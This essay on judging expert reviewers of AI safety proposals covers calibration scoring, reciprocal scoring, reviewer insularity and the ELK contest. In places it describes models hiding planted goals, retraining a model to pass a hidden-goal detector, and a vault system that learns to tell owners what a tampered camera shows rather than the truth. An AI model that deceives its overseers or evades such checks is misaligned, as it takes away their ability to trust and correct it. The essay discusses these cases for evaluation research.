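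The weights of individual experts are much less stable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight on at least one set, and for seven of them it ranged from none to all of the weight, depending on which questions were included. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical ranges on ten questions, though one also had the median exactly right on four of them. The more accurate expert scored lower, 0.39 against 0.83, because of how the model sorts answers that fall on a boundary. Hanea and Nane advise organisers to use at least 15 seed questions and not to give much importance to differences between scores above 0.05. The choice of measure may matter as well. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*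 (2025) tried five measures on the same 49 studies and found that they behave differently.

A foundation with no time to write seed questions can still get much of the benefit by asking reviewers for ranges. In Cooke and colleagues' data, a plain average of everyone's medians had errors 1.65 times as large as those of the best performance-weighted method, and 1.46 times as large as those of a method that combined the full ranges with equal weights.

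A more serious objection is that seed questions may test the wrong skill. The model assumes that people who do well on them will also do well on the real questions. Hanea and Nane therefore prefer forecasts on the same subject, and treat known facts from a neighbouring subject as a last resort. They also cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Reviewers need both skills to assess a claim chain. The problem is worst for catastrophic harm, because forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions has not correlated with their views on long-run risk. Organisers can reduce the problem by writing separate seed questions for each link of the chain and using each set of scores only for its own link.

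### Seed questions for the two proposals

The questions below would all have answers within about six months. The answers are percentages because the classical model works with continuous quantities. Small counts are a problem because someone who expects one failure in ten can only give zero as a low value, so they can't give a proper range.

| Link of the chain | Check for hidden goals | 72-hour reporting rule |
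|---|---|---|
| Does it detect what it should? | An outside team plants goals in half of 40 models. What share of the planted goals will a given method find in a week, and what share of the clean models will it wrongly flag? | Of the AI incidents that become public in the next three months, what share will a panel of lawyers class as reportable under New York's definition? |
| Would developers adopt it? | Of the safety reports that developers publish with new models in the next six months, what share will describe an outside team's examination of the model's internals? | In a data-protection regulator's next quarterly figures, what share of breach reports will have missed the legal deadline? |
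| Could it be evaded? | A second team retrains the models to pass the check. What share will pass with the planted goal intact? | Of the AI incidents that become public in the next three months, what share will someone outside the company disclose first? |
| Would it change a decision? | What share of the developers' safety reports will describe a release that the company delayed or altered because of a test? | In what share of the incidents will the developer withdraw or change the model within 30 days? |
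| Would harm fall? | None | None |

The contests with planted goals are the best of these because the reviewer's task is nearly the same as the real one, though they don't cover goals that nobody planted. The questions about safety reports are weaker, since companies choose what to publish and a reviewer could score well by understanding their publicity. The breach question tests only whether someone knows how companies generally treat legal deadlines. New York's incident reports would be a better source, but only the state office that receives them could use them to score reviewers.

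Organisers can reach 15 questions for a link by repeating the same question across several methods, kinds of planted goal or types of incident. They should exclude anyone who can look up or influence the answer, such as a company's safety staff when the question is about that company's unpublished report.

For the last link, which has no seed questions, organisers can only compare a reviewer's answers with one another, or with other people's.

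### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio

*Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003) starts from the premise that any expert must tell different cases apart and treat similar cases alike. It combines these two abilities in the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio, which is discrimination divided by inconsistency and can be calculated without knowing the right answers.

Suppose a foundation asks reviewers to score four proposals from 0 to 10, and then to score the same four again a month later. With two scores per proposal, the usual calculation is:

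discrimination = 2 × Σ (proposal's average − overall average)² ÷ 3

inconsistency = Σ (score − proposal's average)² ÷ 4

The first sum runs over the four proposals and the second over all eight scores. Each sum is divided by its number of independent differences, which is 3 for the first and 4 for the second.

| Reviewer | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 | Proposal 4 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Ratio |
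|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2, 3 | 5, 5 | 8, 7 | 4, 6 | 8.33 | 0.75 | 11.1 |
| E | 1, 4 | 3, 7 | 9, 6 | 4, 6 | 8.33 | 4.75 | 1.8 |

Reviewer D's averages are 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 5, and the overall average is 5. The squared distances from the overall average add up to 12.5, which makes discrimination 25 ÷ 3, or 8.33. The eight scores lie close to their own averages. Their squared distances add up to 3, so inconsistency is 0.75. Reviewer E has the same averages but changes their mind far more between readings. A foundation that asked E only once would have received scores that depended heavily on which day it asked.

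A reviewer can be consistently wrong. Someone who scored proposals by the fame of the applicant's university would separate them sharply, repeat the scores exactly, and get an infinite ratio. In experiments on mental arithmetic and golf putting, where the right results are obvious, people with higher ratios tended to be more accurate, but the relationship was only moderate. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. The three groups' ratios did not differ significantly and were unrelated to flight experience. Either the pilots were no better than the others at judging weather risk, or the ratio failed to detect that they were better.

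Organisers can detect reviewers who judge proposals by the applicant's university by including two proposals that differ only in the university named, and another two that differ only in that one has a serious flaw. The reviewer should score the first pair alike and the second pair differently. The full set must include proposals of clearly unequal quality, because a reviewer who correctly gave equally good proposals the same score would do badly on discrimination. Organisers should also disguise repeated proposals so that the ratio doesn't measure memory. Even then, a high ratio is only weak evidence of good judgement, though a low one is a good reason not to rely on a reviewer's scores, whatever their reputation.

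### Bayesian truth serum

Reviewers sometimes have a reason not to say what they think. A researcher who lives on interpretability grants may hesitate to tell a foundation that the check for hidden goals won't work, especially if most colleagues seem to believe in it. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, devised a scoring rule for such questions, where nobody can check the answer. Respondents give their own answer and also predict what share of the group will give each answer. The rule then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted:

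score = ln(actual share of your answer ÷ average predicted share of it)
+ Σ actual share × ln(your predicted share ÷ actual share)

The average is a geometric mean, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The second line rewards good predictions of the group's answers, and its maximum is zero.

Suppose a foundation asks 20 reviewers whether a bad result from the check would lead most companies to delay a release. Eight answer yes and predict that 35% of the group will say yes. Twelve answer no and predict that 20% will say yes. The average predictions are about 25% for yes and 74% for no. Yes was more common than predicted, at 40%, so it scores ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or 0.47. No was less common than predicted, at 60%, so it scores −0.20. Adding the second line brings each reviewer who said yes to about 0.5 and each who said no to about −0.3, although no was the majority answer.

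The rule works because people reasonably treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think, so those who hold a view expect it to be more common than the rest of the group does. A reviewer who privately believes yes should expect yes answers to be more common than the group predicts on average, even if they expect to be outvoted. Prelec proved that truthful answers give the highest expected score, even for someone in the minority. The proof assumes that everyone else answers truthfully and that the group is very large and shares the same starting beliefs.

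Later versions of the rule work with small groups, but they still assume that respondents share starting beliefs, which is a lot to ask of a pre-paradigmatic field. The rule also rewards candid answers whether or not they are right. The eight who said yes would have won even if no company ever delayed a release. They may all have learned the subject from the same teacher, and the group may not have realised how many of that teacher's pupils it included.

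A foundation can reduce this risk by first trying the rule on seed questions, to see whether high scorers were also correct. Without seed questions, the rule is better suited to finding out what reviewers privately believe than to deciding whom to trust. If more reviewers give a minority answer than the group predicted, the foundation has reason to ask them for their evidence.

### Reciprocal scoring

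Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a different way to reward effort on a question that will never have a checkable answer. Organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, split them into two groups that cannot communicate, and ask each person to predict the median answer of the other group. The penalty is the squared distance between the two:

penalty = (your answer − the other group's median)²

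Suppose two panels estimate how much the reporting rule would reduce serious incidents, and the second panel's median is 10%. Each member of the first panel is penalised by the square of the difference between their estimate and that median, so someone who said 12% gets a penalty of 4 and someone who said 40% gets 900. If everyone expects the other panel to study the question carefully, each member's best guess at its median is their own best estimate of the truth.

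The wording of the question matters too. Legislators are more likely to pass a reporting rule after a bad run of accidents, so a reviewer who thinks the rule works might still predict more accidents in states that have it. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for estimates of the outcome both as things stand and assuming the government adopts the measure immediately. The difference between the two is the estimated effect.

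In a test of reciprocal scoring, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, about four weeks ahead. The outcome group could win a bonus for coming close to what actually happened. The reciprocal group could win one for coming close to the answers of a panel of superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments. A control group could win a bonus only by lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the reciprocal group had a median of −0.52, almost the same as the outcome group's −0.53, while the control group had −0.34. On a measure that used the participants' full ranges, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the outcome group.

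So the method can replace real outcomes as an incentive, at least when the reviewers on the other panel are good. Two panels of careless reviewers could also do well by giving the same lazy answer, such as zero. Karger and colleagues show that this strategy stops being stable if participants know that somebody will always do the work and the prize is large enough to make matching that person worthwhile.

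Private knowledge is a harder problem. A reviewer who has negotiated access to unreleased models may know that companies will refuse the check, but reporting this lowers their score if the other panel doesn't know it. Karger and colleagues' remedy is to use large teams. If each person has a 10% chance of finding a fact, a team of 50 will miss it 0.5% of the time. A team of five, which is closer to what a foundation could assemble, would miss it 59% of the time. A foundation would therefore do better to collect practitioners' inside knowledge openly, before the scoring begins.

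Reciprocal scoring can also reward a shared mistake. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of experienced forecasters to estimate how many American lives each of 13 COVID-19 policies would save. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Later studies supported parts of the ranking, such as placing a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people low, but found only weak evidence for a stay-at-home order, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. The forecasters' median estimate for American COVID-19 deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, but the country had recorded nearly 317,000 by the end of that September.

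*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) suggests judging measures against existential risks by reciprocal scoring, in which two panels are scored on how well they predict each other's forecasts, because nobody will be able to check those forecasts against outcomes in time. Organisers can at least give the panels different backgrounds, such as alignment research and accident investigation, so that they are less likely to share blind spots. If both panels then estimated that a safety measure would cut catastrophic risk by a fifth, a funder would know that the estimate didn't come from one school of thought, but it could still be wrong.

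## Alignment and AI governance researchers

A foundation that wants an opinion on the check for hidden goals will probably turn first to alignment researchers, and a legislature thinking of copying New York's reporting rule will probably turn to AI governance researchers. Both groups have usually read the earlier proposals and know why some of them failed. They also share a vocabulary, which saves a panel time because many AI researchers outside the field don't know its concepts.

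### Knowing how earlier attempts failed

Work on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report truthfully what it knows, shows the value of this kind of knowledge. Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, explains the problem using an AI system that operates the defences of a vault containing a diamond. The vault's owners want to train the system to tell them whether a robber has taken the diamond, but a robber might tamper with the camera so that the owners still see the diamond after it is gone.

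If the system is rewarded for answers that people judge to be correct, it may learn to say what a person watching the camera would believe instead of telling the truth. Training can't distinguish between the two as long as the camera works, because both earn the same reward.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which posed the problem, collected the ways proposed solutions fail. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists nine features of a possible world that a new proposal must handle. For example, training the system to prefer the simplest way of answering fails if imitating a person is simpler than translating the system's own knowledge into human terms. Training it to prefer the way that takes the least computation fails if imitation is also quicker. A newcomer might suggest either idea, but someone who knows the list can reject both in minutes. ARC paid four people between $1,000 and $5,000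 each for early proposals and added to the list the counterexamples that defeated those proposals.

The same knowledge would help with the check for hidden goals. If the team trains its detector on cases where people could tell a model was deceiving them, a reviewer who knows the ELK problem would ask whether the detector has learned to recognise deception in general or only the deception that people notice. A governance researcher would notice that New York's definition covers little of what happens before anyone is harmed.

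### Chosen views and shared interests

Most alignment researchers chose the field because they think advanced AI is dangerous, and this may affect how they read evidence. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes researchers who compare the study of "scheming" (AI systems covertly pursuing their own aims) with the ape language research of 50 years ago. They warn that worried researchers may over-interpret signs of rogue behaviour, and that a small, overlapping group of authors writes most of the papers reporting it.

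Believing that AI is dangerous might make one reviewer eager to try anything and convince another that no available measure is enough. A reviewer's speciality is a more direct problem, because people who spend years on interpretability usually expect it to work. Others in the field disagree. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grant-makers. A foundation could therefore get opposite advice about interpretability depending on which alignment researcher it asked.

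Reviewers may also have a stake in the decision. An interpretability researcher might hope to join the project, or might be competing with it for the same grant. Much of the field's money comes from a few sources. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Researchers, funders and company staff often live in the same few cities, and many are friends or partners. If reviewers work for AI companies, their employers may also control what they publish. A former researcher at OpenAI told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be face a much lower bar at OpenAI than claims about its downsides.

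Researchers who know one another can share unfinished results and respond to a new model within days, whereas even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. But their closeness also makes their agreement weaker evidence, as Goldman warned.

### Esteem that goes in a circle

A more basic objection is that the field's way of deciding whose judgement to trust may be circular. If good work is whatever respected researchers call good, and researchers earn respect by producing such work, respect may have little to do with being right. Ambitious newcomers then have a reason to aim for work that looks good to respected researchers.

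Anyone who wants to join the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss alignment, must gain "significant trust" from existing members. The moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for Dovetail, told Transformer that it is much easier to deal with someone he already knows than with a stranger from the internet.

The process resembles PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages, in which a link counts for more if it comes from a page that itself ranks highly. Suppose a field has two schools of equal size, and each researcher's praise counts in proportion to their own standing. Members of the first school give 90% of their praise to one another and 10% to the second school. Members of the second give 70% to one another and 30% to the first. Standing shifts between the schools until the flows balance:

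0.1 × first school's share = 0.3 × second school's share

The first school ends up with 75% of the standing whether its theories are true or false, because the calculation uses only who praises whom. A funder who asked the most respected people to name more reviewers would probably get a panel from the first school.

In every field, researchers are esteemed partly because other esteemed researchers praise them, but a chemist whose reactions don't work eventually loses some of that esteem. Reputation is a better guide to expertise when it also depends on something other than praise. Test results affect reputations for detecting planted goals, but nothing comparable affects reputations for understanding catastrophes, so a funder should give reputation less weight in the second case.

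### Whether argument can supply feedback

Some alignment researchers would reply that they get quick feedback from argument. One person proposes a training method, and another describes a situation in which it would fail. The first must then revise the method or show that the situation is impossible. Someone who has been through this hundreds of times has been told many times why they were wrong. Mathematicians learn in much the same way, without running experiments.

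The comparison with mathematics holds only partly, because mathematicians agree on what makes a step in a proof valid, while alignment researchers may disagree about whether an imagined situation could occur. When they do, people from the same circle judge both the proposal and the counterexample.

Such feedback also teaches more about failure than about success. ARC looks for a method that works in the worst case, and says the situations it imagines may or may not come up in practice. A reviewer trained this way should be good at finding flaws in a proposal, but may have little idea how often those flaws would cause problems with a real model. A foundation can use the reviewer's list of flaws and ask someone else, or run a test, to find out how much they matter.

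The Alignment Research Center (ARC) applied its way of judging proposals in early 2022, when it offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas about the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). To qualify, a proposal had to survive every counterexample on ARC's list. Entrants did not need to run experiments, and ARC awarded the prizes at its own discretion. It told entrants that it would hold methods based only on a model's behaviour to a higher standard than methods that also used the model's internal structure, because it doubted that the first kind could work. If that doubt was mistaken, the contest would have favoured the wrong proposals.

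ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the judges evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and gave eight of them a total of $70,000. It adds that the judges would also have awarded $15,000 to Karnofsky, a grant-maker, but he was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize, which was for a new proposal that ARC found especially promising or needed a new idea to break.

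Later events don't show whether the judges chose well. ARC went on to publish a paper on a different open problem, how to formalise the presumption that quantities are independent unless there is reason to think otherwise, and described it as central to its approach to ELK. Jacob Hilton, one of the first-round winners, now runs ARC. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, the contest was mostly a way for ARC, which then had a staff of two, to find people it might hire. By that measure it may have succeeded, although Hilton was already working at OpenAI. But one would expect a future head of ARC to win its prize whether the judges recognised talent or rewarded people who thought as they did.

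A contest like this can show that a proposal avoids known mistakes. To learn whether the judges could also identify methods that work, someone would have to build several winning and losing proposals and compare them on real models.

Later contests have tried to bring in more outsiders. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 for ideas on two other alignment problems and required no experience in AI safety. Open entry widens the range of proposals but doesn't make the judging more independent if the judges still come from the same circle.

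### Reviewers who work close to the topic

Medical research has better evidence on whether insiders help or harm a review. The US National Institutes of Health uses committees of working scientists to score grant applications. Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) examined whether these scientists judge applications in their own area differently.

An earlier draft, Li's *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), describes the method in detail. It covers almost 100,000 applications and counts a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Better scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would confuse relatedness with quality. Each committee has "permanent" members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who have similar qualifications but less influence. To separate relatedness from quality,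 Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by equal numbers of reviewers but different numbers of permanent members.

Li measured the quality of each application by counting later citations to papers on its subject. This worked even for rejected applications, because applicants for these large grants have often nearly finished the research and publish it anyway.

In the draft, each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, the same effect as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. Reviewers therefore favoured work related to their own, but they also judged it more accurately. The correlation between scores and outcomes was more than 50% higher for applicants related to at least one permanent member. The published paper concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. According to the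 American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimates that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%.

That is a small advantage, and it leaves out some costs of bias. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, Love reports Li's point that researchers who expect a panel to be biased against their field may put less effort into their research and applications. Quality is also measured by citations, which are themselves a form of esteem from other scientists. Biomedical citations at least respond to experiments and clinical results, but in alignment theory the same measure could make a closed group of researchers who cite one another appear to have good judgement.

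An experiment at an American medical school seems to suggest the opposite. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, worked with the administrators of a grant programme for research on endocrine-related disease. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers, from both inside and outside that field, and randomly assigned each one 15 of the 150 proposals. The evaluators gave 2,130 scores in total, rating each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was judging it.

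Boudreau and colleagues measured closeness by comparing the standard medical keywords for each proposal with those for the evaluator's own papers. The most distant evaluators scored proposals about a point higher than the closest. That is a large effect, since the standard deviation of scores was only 1.7 points after allowing for differences between proposals and between evaluators. Evaluators who had never published on the disease area gave scores 0.37 points higher on average than those who had.

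Both results can be true because the studies defined "close" differently. Li's reviewers could see the applicant's name and had cited that person's work, so many of them probably thought well of it. The evaluators in the experiment shared only a subject with an anonymous author. Boudreau and colleagues also point out that NIH committees discuss applications openly, whereas their own evaluators worked alone. Knowing a subject may help people see a proposal's flaws, while ties to the applicant or to a line of research may make them more generous. Neither study tested this directly.

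Boudreau and colleagues looked for signs that evaluators were protecting their own interests. Evaluators who marked down rivals would be expected to be harshest on the closest proposals, or on proposals that were both close and novel, but the study found neither pattern. They think that experts simply notice more problems, although they had no measure of the proposals' true quality to confirm it.

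Boudreau and colleagues also found that evaluators gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, as measured by keyword combinations that had never appeared in the medical literature. This finding is less secure, because nobody can assign novelty at random and the estimated penalty between the least and most novel proposals was 2.67 points with many statistical controls but only 0.25 without them. The researchers can't rule out that very novel ideas are worse on average. If the penalty is a mistake, adding reviewers won't remove it, because reviewers all tend to make it.

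These studies suggest that a foundation should keep insiders on its panel but change how it uses them. It can remove applicants' names, though in a field as small as alignment some reviewers will guess them. It should also have the same reviewers score every competing proposal. If an interpretability specialist scored the check for hidden goals and a more distant reviewer scored its rival, the check could score about a point lower out of ten just because of who reviewed it. This evidence is less useful to a legislature, because both studies concern research grants, and a governance researcher who helped draft a rule is closer to it than any of these reviewers was to a proposal.

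### What happens when someone carries out the idea

A citation count is still an indirect measure of whether reviewers were right. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had people carry out research ideas that experts had already scored. The 43 ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, and six were about safety. Human researchers had written 19 of the 43, and an AI system based on the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24.

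Si and colleagues randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of dataset but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects on much the same form as the first reviewers used. The table gives average scores out of 10 and the correlation between an idea's two scores.

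| Score | Human ideas: before | After | Correlation | AI ideas: before | After | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.08 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 0.21 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |

The first reviewers had preferred the AI system's ideas on every measure, but that advantage disappeared once people tried the ideas. The result is weak evidence about newer models' ideas, but it shows that experts can systematically overrate a whole class of proposals. For the human ideas, the reviewers' effectiveness ratings were about right on average, but they couldn't tell which ideas would be effective (the correlation was 0.02).

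The study is too small to show that experts have no foresight. With 19 human ideas, an overall correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to almost 0.6. Different people gave the two sets of scores, and disagreement among reviewers lowers a correlation even when their judgement is sound. The study also covers only prompting methods, which are a narrow kind of research.

The reviewers' comments help explain the gap. Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed that the method would work and scored its value on that basis. One wrote that the result was hard to predict but the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished projects looked at the results, and also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and poor experimental design, which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

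Research outcomes are partly predictable, however. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes an AI system that read descriptions of two research ideas and, 77% of the time, picked the one that did better on a set of benchmarks, against 50% for guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports 77.1% on a similar task with a small model trained on past results. Seed questions for alignment researchers could therefore ask which of two interpretability methods did better in unpublished results.

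A foundation should also ask reviewers separately how likely a proposal is to work and how much it would be worth if it did. Suppose one version of a proposal has a 20% chance of working and would be worth 8 out of 10 if it did, while a more modest version has a 70% chance and would be worth 5. A reviewer who assumes both will work would choose the first, even though its expected value is 1.6 and the second's is 3.5.

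A small trial may be more useful than another opinion. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour and a $600 bonus, so labour for an average project cost about $2,700, plus computing. Experienced interpretability researchers would charge more, but a foundation could still pay for a few weeks' work on a handful of models with planted goals and show its reviewers the results before deciding on the full grant.

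## Specialists from adjacent fields

A foundation worried that alignment researchers depend too much on one another can look for reviewers in neighbouring fields. A security engineer or an economist rarely needs the same grants or the good opinion of the same few people. Many of these specialists have also had feedback on a problem that resembles one link of a claim chain. But they may miss flaws that an insider would notice. Boudreau and colleagues gave this explanation for why distant evaluators gave higher scores in their medical experiment.

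Each kind of specialist is likely to be useful on a different link.

| Specialist | What they can probably judge | Where the comparison with AI may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers outside safety | Whether a detection method will still work on a new model | They seldom test models that might be trying to pass |
| Security engineers | How someone could evade a measure | Their usual opponent is a person, not the model under test |
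| Safety engineers | Whether staff report failures, and whether managers act on the reports | They often have failure rates for familiar parts, and nobody has these for hidden goals |
| Biosecurity specialists | Which obstacles would stop a biological attack, and so whether a measure adds another | Many AI incidents have nothing to do with biology |
| Economists | Whether companies would find it cheaper to comply or to avoid a rule | Few comparable rules have existed long enough to study |
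| Lawyers | Which events a legal definition covers, and what a developer could leave out | Knowing what a developer must report doesn't show whether the developer would notice it |

Which specialists a funder invites depends on how it describes the problem. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, give the example of sheep farming in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from the Chernobyl accident. Government scientists thought the problem was about radioactive half-lives, soils and vegetation, so they saw no use for the farmers' knowledge. Had they described it as the ecology of sheep farming on radioactive pastures, the farmers would obviously have belonged in the discussion. Similarly, a foundation that sees the check for hidden goals as a problem of reading a network's internals will invite interpretability and machine-learning researchers. If it sees the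 check as a way to stop companies releasing dangerous models, it will also want an economist and someone who has seen release decisions made.

### Two kinds of referred expertise

Collins and colleagues now distinguish two kinds of referred expertise, the use of one field's expertise in another. *Technical referred expertise* is technical knowledge from one field applied in another, as when a high-energy physicist works on gravitational waves. It transfers only if the person also has interactional expertise in the second field. *Referred discrimination* is skill at judging experts. For instance, managers who have worked with scientists know that people who champion an approach often insist that rival ideas won't work and that their own is simple and ready to use. The managers have learned when to discount such claims and can do so in a new field without understanding its technical content.

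A former head of an aviation regulator could help a foundation judge an applicant's promises almost immediately, but would need to learn a lot about AI before saying whether a reporting rule covers the right events.

Some outside help requires no transfer. Collins and colleagues call it a "deliverable" when a specialist completes a defined task and the field's own experts take responsibility for using the result. For example, a statistician could calculate how many models with planted goals a trial needs without knowing how to detect those goals.

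### Ballantyne's argument against trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2018) explains why funders should be wary of experts who make claims outside their own field. Linus Pauling, for example, won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found it didn't work.

Pauling's case is easy to recognise. Ballantyne is more concerned with "hybridized" questions, which call for evidence or skills from two or more fields. The argument runs roughly as follows:

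1. Nobody can answer a hybridized question reliably or responsibly without the relevant evidence and skills from each field.
2. An expert in only one of the fields usually lacks some of these.
3. An expert who knows this and still gives a confident answer has therefore formed a judgement in a faulty way.
4. That is a reason to lower one's confidence, unless one has a good defence.
5. Good defences are rarely available.
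6. So experts in a single field should usually either learn the other field or keep their confident answers to questions within their own.

A possible objection to the first premise is that a single field's methods are sometimes enough, just as a mechanic who has run one reliable test on an engine can ignore a slower test for the same fault. Ballantyne replies that someone who recognises a question as hybridized already has reason to doubt that one field's methods are enough to answer it.

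This reply is weaker when a reviewer rejects an intervention, because showing that one of the claims it depends on is false is enough. If an intervention needs access to companies' models, an economist who can show that companies would refuse it can reject the intervention without knowing interpretability.

The fifth premise depends on three defences. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as a machine-learning researcher might say of alignment theory. Ballantyne accepts this defence against astrology, but points out that outsiders can easily dismiss a field as worthless and have difficulty judging whether it is. Another is that the trespasser's own field has evidence that settles the question, but then the trespasser needs to explain why informed people still disagree.

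The third defence is that the trespasser's skills transfer. Ballantyne tests this against psychological research. In one experiment, boys shot at an underwater target with an air gun. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, the boys who had first learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it. But people who had solved a puzzle about medicine often failed to solve one about warfare that had the same structure.

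People can also apply a skill to a problem it doesn't fit. Researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number, and one explained that adding is what you do in problems like this. A specialist in aviation safety could make a subtler mistake of this kind by applying the reporting rule to AI. Pilots usually know when two aircraft have nearly collided, but a developer may not know that a model has deceived it.

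Ballantyne concludes that experts have good reason to expect their expertise to transfer when they know that two problems share a deep structure, and otherwise need a track record in the new field. A security engineer's experience is more likely to transfer to the check if the danger is that a company trains its model to pass, since that resembles an attacker adjusting malicious software until a scanner misses it. It is less likely to transfer if the danger is that the detector looks for the wrong thing.

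One objection to this argument is that hardly anyone is an expert in every field that an AI safety intervention involves. Alignment researchers trespass when they predict how executives would respond to a bad result, and lawyers do when they assume that engineers can detect deception. If trespassers had to keep quiet, nobody could review the intervention. Ballantyne largely accepts this and suspects that people must trespass to answer most important questions. But Ballantyne suggests that they should never do it alone, since a colleague from the other field can supply missing evidence and test the answer.

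In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, Noahpinion also challenges Ballantyne over who draws the boundaries between fields. This matters in AI safety because researchers disagree about what the field includes, and those already inside could call any critic a trespasser. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided that the trespasser knows how and to whom to defer. That condition is hard to meet when rival schools give different answers.

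A panel can avoid some trespassing by asking for conditional judgements, which Ballantyne counts as within an expert's own field. A security engineer might say, "If the company can run the detector as often as it likes, it can train a model to pass." An interpretability researcher can then say whether the detector would work if the company had only limited access to it, and someone who has negotiated with companies can say what access companies would demand.

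### What machine-learning researchers know about safety

Many machine-learning researchers don't know the basic terms of alignment research, even though their discipline seems the closest to it. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with such terms and their views on risk in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

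One term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. For "scalable oversight", supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people, 58% had at most heard of the term. Respondents weren't familiar with all the specialised terms of their own field either, since 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in machine learning theory.

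The least concerned respondents also tended to be the least familiar with safety concepts. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a weak correlation (−0.23) with the belief that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The gap was wider on another question, where 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

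The low concern might come from ignorance, since people who have never encountered the argument for a danger have less reason to fear it. This is the explanation Field leans towards. But the causation might equally run the other way, because people who think a danger is remote or fanciful are unlikely to read much about it.

Field's survey included a relevant experiment in which respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterward, but not by enough to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main cause, one might expect a larger change. Still, the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey.

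The sample may also have created part of the pattern. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also supported the study. They knew the vocabulary and were worried, so including them could produce a correlation even if familiarity and worry were unrelated among everyone else. Only seven of them seem to have answered the nine belief questions, since their average answers are all multiples of one seventh. Only about 10% of the people invited to the study took part, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply.

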